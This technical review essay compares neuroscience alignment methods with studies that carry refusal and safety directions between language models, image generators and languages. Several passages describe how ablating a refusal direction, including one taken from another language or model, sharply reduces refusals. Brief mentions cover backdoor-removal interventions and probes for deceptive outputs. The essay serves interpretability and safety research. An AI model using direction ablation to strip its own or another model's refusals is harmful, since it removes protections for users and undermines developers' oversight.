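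In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied three monkeys that moved a handle from the center of a workspace toward one of eight targets. They reduced each recording to ten principal components and aligned 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys. After alignment, activity in two monkeys was nearly as similar as activity in two sets of trials from one monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted a second monkey's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey, and much better than without alignment.

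Alignment methods search for similarity, so they find some even in unrelated data. To measure how much, Safaie and colleagues aligned randomly chosen stretches of the recordings, as well as artificial data with the same overall statistics as the real activity. Both gave much lower correlations. The team also trained artificial networks to make the same reaches while penalizing any similarity to the internal activity of other networks. These networks still reached accurately but their activity aligned poorly, so two systems can behave alike without sharing internal dynamics.

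Hyperalignment does a similar job for brain scans. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space*, used people's brain responses to a movie to align them in a common space. A classifier trained on other people's responses then worked as well as one trained on the person's own, and far better than when the researchers matched only the anatomy of the brains. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the usual procedure. The procedure rotates a second person's data to match the first's, averages the two, aligns the next person's data to that average, and so on, then aligns everyone's data again to the resulting template. For that paper, the researchers fitted the rotations on three parts of a nature documentary and tested them on a fourth.

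### Three ways to fit a map

Suppose models A and B read the same prompts, and X and Y are their centered tables of activations, as in centered kernel alignment. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation Q, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings XQ as close as possible to Y:

minimize ‖XQ − Y‖², where QᵀQ = I

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which splits that matrix into two rotations, U and Vᵀ, with a set of stretches Σ between them. Leaving out the stretches gives the answer:

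XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so Q = UVᵀ

For example, suppose model A places four prompts at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and model B places them at (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). The matrix XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), so its stretches are 8 and 2. Replacing both with 1 gives Q, a quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Q maps the direction (1, 0) in model A to (0, 1) in model B.

A rotation preserves distances, as Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) note in *Hyperalignment*, so it can't move two groups of prompts farther apart if they lie close together in model A, even if they are far apart in model B. If the models have different numbers of coordinates, Procrustes can preserve distances only approximately.

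Ridge regression allows any linear map W but penalizes large weights:

minimize ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

A ridge map can stretch some directions and flatten others, so it preserves neither distances nor angles. The penalty shrinks the map most along directions where the prompts vary least. If the squared values along a principal component of X add up to s², the penalty multiplies the map along that component by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.99 when s² is 100 but only 0.09 when s² is 0.1. Harmless prompts may vary very little along a refusal direction, so a map fitted to them could lose most of that direction.

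*PRISM* (2026) uses ridge regression to carry directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. It first reduces the activations to the leading principal components computed from harmless inputs, so the map loses anything outside those components.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Safaie and colleagues used for most of their work, finds a direction a in model A and a direction b in model B such that the scores Xa and Yb correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this search, requiring each new pair's scores to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation ignores scale, so a direction with almost no variance can count as much as one with a lot. Stretching either space leaves the correlations unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that distances match. Safaie and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Procrustes and got similar results,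 which is stronger evidence than CCA alone that the monkeys' activity had the same shape.

CCA can easily find a spurious match when there are few prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts and each model has 60 coordinates. After centering, each coordinate's scores across the prompts form a vector in a 99-dimensional space, and each model's 60 vectors span a 60-dimensional subspace. The two subspaces must share at least 60 + 60 − 99 = 21 dimensions, so CCA finds 21 perfect correlations even if every activation is random. Safaie and colleagues had ten dimensions and about 1,800 points in time for each monkey session, which makes this much less of a problem.

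Ridge regression with a small penalty can also fit random data almost perfectly when there are more coordinates than prompts. Procrustes is more constrained, but it can overfit too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 100 random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so a rotation can align one random set of points closely with another. A good fit from any of these methods means little unless it holds for new prompts.

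### Refusal directions in language models

The choice of prompts matters for another reason. If a linear map is accurate on both harmful and harmless prompts, it has to carry the difference of means from one model to the other. Averaging XW ≈ Y over each group and subtracting gives

(harmful average in A − harmless average in A) · W ≈ harmful average in B − harmless average in B

If a researcher fits the map between two models on examples that include refusal, the refusal direction transfers because the map was fitted to it. Transfer is more informative when the researcher fits the map only on ordinary prompts, because the map then has to extrapolate to refusal.

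*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) carried over interventions for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Its map connected a single layer in each model, according to *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026). One test in the 2025 paper replaced a model's activation with the mapped version and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. A map could do well on this test with ordinary text and still lose a small component that matters only for refusal.

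Sudakov and colleagues fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about a thousand general prompts and no refusal labels. The maps build each layer's activation from a weighted mixture of all layers of the other model, with weights that depend on the prompt, and then convert the mixture with a small neural network. Earlier methods usually matched each layer with one layer at a similar relative depth.

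For new prompts, the mapped activation was closer to the other model's activation for the same prompt than to that model's activation for any other prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on which model had more layers. The best alternative achieved 69% to 76%. Each layer drew on a band of neighboring layers, and restricting it to a single one made the match worse.

The researchers then tested refusal directions carried over from other models on three collections of harmful requests. They compared the results with no intervention, with five other maps, and with each model's own direction, which they treat as the upper limit. On average across the model pairs, their map affected refusal more than any of the other five did.

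A more accurate map therefore transfers the direction better, which is some evidence that the effect depends on matching the two models. But none of these baselines tests a random direction passed through the same map. The average may also hide large differences between model pairs, since maps to or from Gemma were generally less accurate.

The results for probes were less impressive. After mapping, a probe for wrong answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, only slightly better than with the best simpler map (0.65 to 0.66). It is hard to tell how much the mapping reduced the probe's performance without knowing how well the probe works in its original model.

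### Safety directions in image generators

The most detailed comparison of maps involves an image generator, which uses a text encoder to turn a prompt into activations and then produces a picture from them. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model and added a mapped version to the encoder's activations.

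They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of descriptions, such as one of a man lying still on a sidewalk and one of a bloodied corpse lying there. They fitted the maps on 27,000 Wikipedia texts and image captions. For each pair of models, they rescaled every mapped direction to the same length. The table shows the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe when the prompts came from a benchmark of inappropriate content. The mapped directions come from Llama 3.1 8B.

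| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Generator's own | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Mapped by Procrustes | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Mapped by ridge regression | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Mapped by a small neural network | 11.4% | 12.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% |

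The directions mapped by ridge regression and by the small neural network came within about three percentage points of the generator's own direction. The network did no better than ridge regression, so these results give no evidence that the map needs to be nonlinear.

The Procrustes direction reduced unsafe images even more than the generator's own direction. In Flux1-Schnell, image quality was about the same. In Z-Image-Turbo, however, a standard measure of image quality, for which lower is better, rose from 31.7 without steering to 42.1 with the generator's own direction and 73.5 with Procrustes. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from damaging the images. Procrustes may cause this damage because it carries every component of a direction at full strength, including those that match poorly between the models, which ridge regression shrinks. After rescaling, a Procrustes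 direction could push the encoder further outside its normal range.

Random directions had little effect on the two Flux generators. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, however, they produced more than half the reduction that the generator's own direction produced, and they also made the pictures match their prompts less well. Without this control, the results for those two generators would look like much stronger evidence of transfer than they are.

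Poppi and colleagues also tried a direction computed only from a list of the six harm categories. It reduced unsafe images to 14.9% and 17.9% in the two Flux generators but had little effect in the others. In some models, a rough representation of the topic is apparently enough to produce part of the effect.

These results suggest that language models and text encoders represent violent and sexual content in related ways. They provide little evidence about refusal, because the direction encodes what a picture should contain, and the text encoder doesn't decide whether to refuse.

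### One model, many languages

Comparing languages within one model requires no map, because every language uses the same activation space. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Adding a direction increased refusals, and in most languages the models then refused nearly every harmful request.

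The directions were also approximately parallel across languages. This is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than the interventions are. The prompts were translations of the same two English collections, so a difference in topic between the two collections could also make the directions parallel.

Wang and colleagues argue that models refuse less reliably outside English because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated there. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, where the model refused far less often than in German, so separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation.

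Yoruba was also the only language in the study in which the models had clearly not learned to refuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Without intervention, the model refused 95% of harmful requests in English, 75% in Belarusian, 12% in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik.

When a model already refuses so little, ablation can't change the refusal rate much. Ivanova therefore computes the share of the original refusals that ablation prevents:

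Δ = (refusal rate before − refusal rate after) / refusal rate before

By this measure, the English direction had a large effect in all four languages. The Belarusian direction also transferred well, except to Bashkir, where Δ was 0.13. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik itself, but in Ivanova's figures its Δ was about 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction had a Δ of 0.01 in English and about 0.25 in Belarusian, and ablating it in Bashkir made refusals more common. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to control refusal reliably in any language, which is too strong for Tajik given its effects in English and Belarusian.

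A difference of means should be a poor refusal direction in a language where the model answers most harmful requests, because the average over those requests then reflects little refusal. The choice of layer may also have mattered. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Those two directions were most similar around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar around layers 20 to 25.

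Adding the English direction raised the refusal rate from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the Bashkir direction. So a direction from one language can work in another without being parallel to that language's own direction. Ivanova's experiment covers only one model, and no native speaker of the three languages checked the machine-translated prompts.

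### Telling shared geometry from a flexible map

A direction may work in another model because the two models arrange the relevant concepts in the same way, or because the map between them is flexible enough to create a match. Similar training data can also explain transfer, and may be why the models arrange concepts alike. Developers train on much of the same public text, and their examples of refusals may be similar too. The result may therefore not extend as well to models with different training.

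Random directions test whether any change to the activations of the same size would have the same effect. Activations may barely vary along a random direction, so a stricter control is a mapped direction for something unrelated to safety, such as politeness. If the politeness direction also changed refusal, the effect would not be specific to the refusal direction.

Researchers can test the map by fitting another of the same kind on shuffled pairs, which match each prompt's activation in model A with a different prompt's activation in model B. If a direction still transfers through the shuffled map, its transfer can't depend on the two models representing the same prompts similarly. The direction from the shuffled map needs the same rescaling as the one from the real map. Otherwise, a ridge map might shrink it almost to nothing, and the comparison would mainly show that a weak intervention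 has a weak effect.

A researcher could test the role of training data by taking two base models and training copies of each to refuse different sets of topics. If directions transferred best between copies trained on the same topics, the refusal data would matter most. If they transferred equally well whatever the topics, it would be more likely that the geometry existed before refusal training. Labunets' experiments with different refusal openings show that such controlled training is practical in a small model.

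A further control could be based on the artificial networks that Safaie and colleagues trained. A researcher could train two models to refuse the same requests while penalizing similarity between their activations. If a refusal direction still transferred just as well, the map between the models would probably account for most of the transfer.

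## Where brains and language models differ for these methods

Neuroscientists align recordings from two animals because the electrodes reach different neurons in each. A researcher studying a language model can read every activation and rerun the same prompt, so some of these methods solve problems that don't arise there. Other methods depend on assumptions about time, continuous variables or evenly spread variance that often fail in language models.

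### Missing neurons and noisy trials

A brain recording covers a small fraction of the neurons involved in a behavior. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, cautions that conclusions about a manifold apply only to the neurons sampled. Noise in neurons' responses also raises estimates of dimension. Suppose 100 neurons share one signal with a variance of 100 along a single direction, and each neuron adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine of 1, so the participation ratio is 200²/10,300, or about 3.9, although the shared signal has only one dimension.

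Noise also raises estimates of dimension in real recordings. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimates that visual responses to a large set of natural images have about 150 dimensions. The estimate rises if one doesn't first remove the variation unrelated to the images.

Several standard tools exist largely to deal with this noise. *Embodied sensorimotor control* lists two of them, alongside PCA, as key methods for finding manifolds in motor areas: factor analysis and a variant based on Gaussian processes, which assumes smooth change over time. Factor analysis gives each neuron its own noise term and looks for the variation that neurons share, so it would find one dimension in the example. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* applied factor analysis to monkey visual cortex and found that tens of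 neurons were enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared activity.

A language model has no trial-to-trial noise to remove. Averaging over paraphrases is a poor substitute for averaging over trials, because it may discard the wording that determines whether the model refuses. The tools that remain useful are those that handle small samples of prompts or mismatched coordinates. Five hundred harmful prompts are a small sample of the possible ones, so the sample-size corrections that Chun and colleagues developed still help. Comparing two models still requires representational similarity analysis or an alignment map.

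### Time, layers and tokens

Langdon and colleagues describe a trajectory as the path of a population's activity over time. The same neurons act on one another at every step, so the activity can settle into a stable state, called an attractor. For example, if each new state is half the old one plus 2, a state of 4 stays at 4. If an experimenter pushes it to 8, it moves back toward 4 through 6, 5 and 4.5.

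Each layer of a transformer has its own weights and runs only once per token, so a path across the layers shows successive stages of one computation. Layers add to the residual stream, so a push of 4 units at layer 10 is still there at layer 32 unless a later layer cancels it. The activations are therefore not guaranteed to return to the path after a disturbance.

A path across tokens is closer to time in the brain, since the model applies the same weights to each token and feeds its own output back as input. But attention can use information from every earlier token directly, so the latest activation isn't the model's whole state. A decision can also persist through the written text. Once a model has written "I'm sorry", those words are part of its input and make a refusal more likely to continue, even if its activations contain nothing like an attractor.

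Zhang and colleagues detected jailbreaks using ranks along a path across layers, while Yuan and colleagues measured honest and deceptive segments along a path across tokens. Evidence of stability across layers is weak evidence of stability across tokens, and vice versa.

Brain activity can also jump rather than drift. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) found that activity in the mouse visual cortex switched abruptly among 5 to 11 states per session, so they measured dimension both within and across states. Pooling a language model's activations from before and after it starts to refuse could similarly mix two states, whose difference would affect the estimated dimension.

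### Continuous variables and choices

Head direction and arm movement vary continuously, so a curve or surface naturally describes the activity that represents them. Refusal is often closer to a choice between two options. In the neural circuit models of choice that Langdon and colleagues review, activity settles into one of several separate attractors, each representing one option. These models are probably a better comparison for refusal than the loop that represents head direction.

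With only two options, the averages define only a straight line, so a researcher has to examine the variation within each group to find any more complex structure.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured this variation in chat models. At the formatting token just before the reply, the participation ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B and 10.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. At tokens in the request itself, the ratio was 2.6 to 9.4 times as high. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a narrow channel carries the refusal decision.

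The formatting token is the same for every prompt, however, so its activations can differ only through what attention brings in from earlier tokens. That alone could make their dimension low, whether or not a decision is being made at that token. Measuring the same token in conversations where refusal is not at issue would help separate the two explanations.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a handful of coordinates have values far larger than all the others. Suppose an activation has 101 uncorrelated coordinates with an average of zero. The first has a variance of 10,000, and the other 100, one of which represents harm, have a variance of 1 each. This distorts all the usual measures:

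- The first principal component is the large coordinate, with 99% of the variance, so a plot of the leading components could easily leave out harm.
- The participation ratio is 10,100²/100,000,100, or about 1.02, even though there are 101 independent coordinates.
- Two prompts that both have a value of 100 on the first coordinate have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, whether or not they are both harmful.
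- If a second model has the same first coordinate and 100 unrelated others, its CKA with the first model is above 0.999. Without the shared coordinate, CKA would be near 0, given enough prompts.

Real models can come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in four early transformers. In one layer of BERT, removing a single coordinate changed the similarities so much that the new values explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

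*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found the same mismatch in directions for negation computed from four languages. In Gemma 3 12B, one coordinate of these directions was about 2,200 times as large as the median coordinate. Removing it lowered the average cosine similarity between languages from 0.965 to 0.673, but setting it to zero in the steering vectors changed their success rate by only half a percentage point on average. In the 1B version, removing the largest coordinate instead raised the similarity from 0.540 to 0.642, because it contributed unevenly across languages.

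The problem also affects research on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions for moral content in Qwen2.5 7B, where one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance. The participation ratio was 1.0 before standardizing (dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation) and 39 afterwards. If the other coordinates had varied independently of the largest one, the ratio could have been as high as 2.9, so some of them must vary with it. In Llama 3.1 8B, standardizing raised the ratio from 1.5 to 89.

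These coordinates can also make a common control uninformative. The control estimates how similar unrelated directions would be by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson applied it to Qwen, the 95th percentile of the random directions' cosine similarities was 0.995, so even the similarity of 0.90 between two of the moral directions was unremarkable by that standard. In OLMo-3, where no coordinate dominated, the 95th percentile was only 0.26.

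The distortion depends on the token. At the formatting token before the reply, standardizing raised Llama's ratio only from 10.3 to 14.2. Studies that take activations there, including many on refusal, may be largely unaffected, but researchers would need to check this in each model.

### Corrections and what they cost

Centering is enough when a large coordinate has nearly the same value for every prompt. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3, which accepts both images and text. Activations for safe and unsafe images both lay far along a refusal direction computed from text, because a component common to all images happened to point in that direction. Centering the activations removed this component and separated the two groups.

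Centering doesn't help when the large coordinate varies between prompts, as in the toy example. Standardizing helps, but it gives the same weight to coordinates that barely vary as to the rest. It also makes the result depend on the choice of axes, which population methods otherwise avoid.

Another option is to delete the largest coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five with the most variance before computing CKA. This is safe only if those coordinates don't matter for the behavior, which has to be tested separately. Timkey and van Schijndel also mention rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values without deleting any coordinates.

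*Skin-Deep* uses two other checks that address different problems. It rescales every activation to length one before running PCA. This removes differences in overall size, but a coordinate that dominates the length before rescaling still dominates afterwards. It also compares CKA with a baseline in which one model's prompts are shuffled. In the toy example, shuffling would lower CKA from above 0.999 to nearly 0, so the match is real, but the baseline can't show that it depends on only one of the 101 coordinates.

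### When similarity measures disagree

Cosine similarity and CKA can disagree because cosine similarity compares each activation with its earlier version, while CKA compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. If further training rotated every activation by a quarter turn in a plane, each would have a cosine similarity of 0 with its earlier version, but CKA would stay at 1 because the distances between prompts hadn't changed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. A low cosine similarity means an old probe may no longer work, and a high CKA means the model still arranges the prompts in the same way.

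Text length can affect one measure and not another. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) considers two texts of m and n tokens, with each text's activations averaged over its tokens. If every token's activation is a shared component plus random variation, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

1 − (ρ/2)(1/m + 1/n)

where ρ is the size of the random variation relative to the shared component. With ρ = 1, two unrelated texts of 10 tokens have a similarity of about 0.90, while two unrelated texts of 100 tokens have about 0.99. Long refusals could therefore seem more alike than short ones just because of their length.

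The paper recommends CKA, which avoids this problem because it centers the activations and so removes the shared component. But CKA requires matching tokens in the two texts, which a refusal and an ordinary answer rarely have. Stretching one coordinate also changes CKA, so the paper is wrong to describe it as unaffected by any invertible linear transformation.

Disagreement between methods can also reveal a flaw in the prompts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for six properties related to how a model monitors itself. The differences of means lay mostly along one component, which accounted for at least 68% of their variation in every model. Trained probes for the same properties were nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The paper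 attributes the common component to a signal, present in all six comparisons, that the prompt had been modified.

A researcher who used only the difference of means could have concluded that the six properties were a single property. But the probes don't prove that they are separate either. Ying and colleagues found truth probes that were nearly at right angles and still transferred almost perfectly. They could explain this only after weighting the comparison by covariance.

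### What manifolds explain in neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about what a manifold is evidence of. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* describes two views: a manifold is either a convenient summary of correlated data or a way to reveal more fundamental dynamics. Langdon and colleagues argue that a manifold is "only a descriptive model" unless researchers link it to a causal mechanism. For example, models with quite different wiring can produce the same loop-shaped manifold for head direction.

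Defenders such as Perich and Narain make a stronger claim, that the set of states a circuit can reach is a meaningful biological entity. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, their coauthor Juan Gallego suggested in a deliberately provocative talk that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables and have causal power. The brain-computer interface experiments of Sadtler and colleagues support part of this, since they showed that something keeps activity near the manifold. The wiring could be responsible, in which case the manifold describes the limit without causing it.

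In fruit flies, researchers have linked the manifold to the connections between neurons. A physical ring of neurons has a single bump of activity that follows the fly's heading. When experimenters use light to create a second bump, the first disappears. Detailed maps of the connections confirmed a circuit that theorists had predicted more than 20 years earlier.

Researchers have the complete wiring of an open language model, so they have less reason to stop at describing a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to the fly result when they identified attention heads that use a curve to determine where a line should end. None of the studies of refusal or lying described here has explained a manifold in that much detail.

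### Does low dimension reflect a small recording or a simple task?

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimension in the sensory cortex of rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. Low estimates could therefore just reflect small recordings. Dahmen and colleagues explain why growth might later stop. For N neurons, the participation ratio can be written as

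PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v measures how much the neurons' variances differ, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the spread of those covariances, all relative to the average variance. If v² is 1 and m² + s² is 0.01, the ratio is 33 for 100 neurons, 83 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. Weak correlations have little effect on the dimension in a small recording, but they limit it in a large one because there are so many pairs of neurons. Dahmen and colleagues estimate that the ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons in the mouse visual cortex.

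In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged one million neurons in mice and reached the opposite conclusion. Half the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behavior, but the total number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory did the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier researchers may have underestimated the number of dimensions because they couldn't record enough neurons.

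Wang and colleagues imaged nearly the whole brain of larval zebrafish and found that dimension leveled off as they sampled more neurons at random. They point out that Manley and colleagues used a different estimator, and that estimates based on PCA tend to level off. The choice of neurons matters too, because if a recording expands through a region where neighboring neurons do similar things, dimension can keep rising as the recording reaches neurons with new functions.

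Defenders of manifolds reply that their theory limits only the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. According to an essay in The Transmitter, activity could fill as many linear dimensions as there are neurons and still fit the theory. However, animals' behavior in typical laboratory tasks is itself low-dimensional, according to the same essay.

That concession matters more for language models than the dispute about neuron counts, because researchers can already include every coordinate. But they still choose the prompts, and prompts that cover only a few topics in a uniform style tend to give a low estimate of dimension even if the model represents harm in many ways. A low estimate is better evidence about the model if it stays low as researchers add topics, formats and languages.

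### Decodable but not used

Neuroscientists also dispute whether the brain uses the information that they can decode from it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested whether OLMo-3 7B uses decodable moral content when deciding whether to refuse. A linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. For 42 pairs of closely matched requests, the study then copied only the part of the activation that represented moral content from one request to the other. This reproduced about two-thirds of the effect that copying the whole activation had on the model's moral judgments, but only about a quarter of the effect on refusal.

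So even perfectly decodable information can have a limited role in refusal. The experiment covers one model, and a similar test in Llama 3.1 8B suggested that its refusals depend on moral content more broadly. The refusal direction in OLMo-3 also ranked in the bottom tenth of the model's dimensions by variance, so PCA could easily discard it while keeping moral content that had less influence on refusal.

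### The prompts, lies and models in the sample

An experimenter can measure the direction of an animal's head with a camera, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. Harm, by contrast, is a human category that developers define differently and revise, so a manifold of harmful requests partly reflects the judgments of whoever labeled the requests.

The prompts come from researchers too, often from the same few collections. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) used a typical set of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 520 harmless ones from Alpaca. Its two probes in Llama 3.1 8B were 99.5% and 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. We can learn little from such scores about how the model represents harm unless the harmless prompts match the harmful ones. Agreement between studies that use the same collections is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the studies may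 all have picked up the same quirks in the prompts.

Researchers instructed the models to tell many of the lies, so a model may represent compliance or role-play without any intention to mislead the person it is talking to. Sycophantic answers and the trained secrets in Liars' Bench are closer to lies that a user might encounter, but researchers still had to create the situations, and they often can't be sure what the model believed.

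Most of the models in these studies are open, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers need access to the activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Gurnee and colleagues studied at Anthropic, is a rare exception. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and many reason at length or act over many steps before they finish a task. Whether they refuse or deceive may be determined partway through, which a study of the last prompt token would miss. Controlling refusal took more directions in Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, than in Qwen2.5 7B.

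Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem, because thousands of prompts run through one model are still evidence about only one model. Two models from the same family also share much of their training data and methods, so they are less independent than two animals. To learn whether a geometric result is general, researchers would have to repeat it in models from different developers, including some of the strongest. For closed models, the developers would have to run the analysis or give outsiders access to activations.
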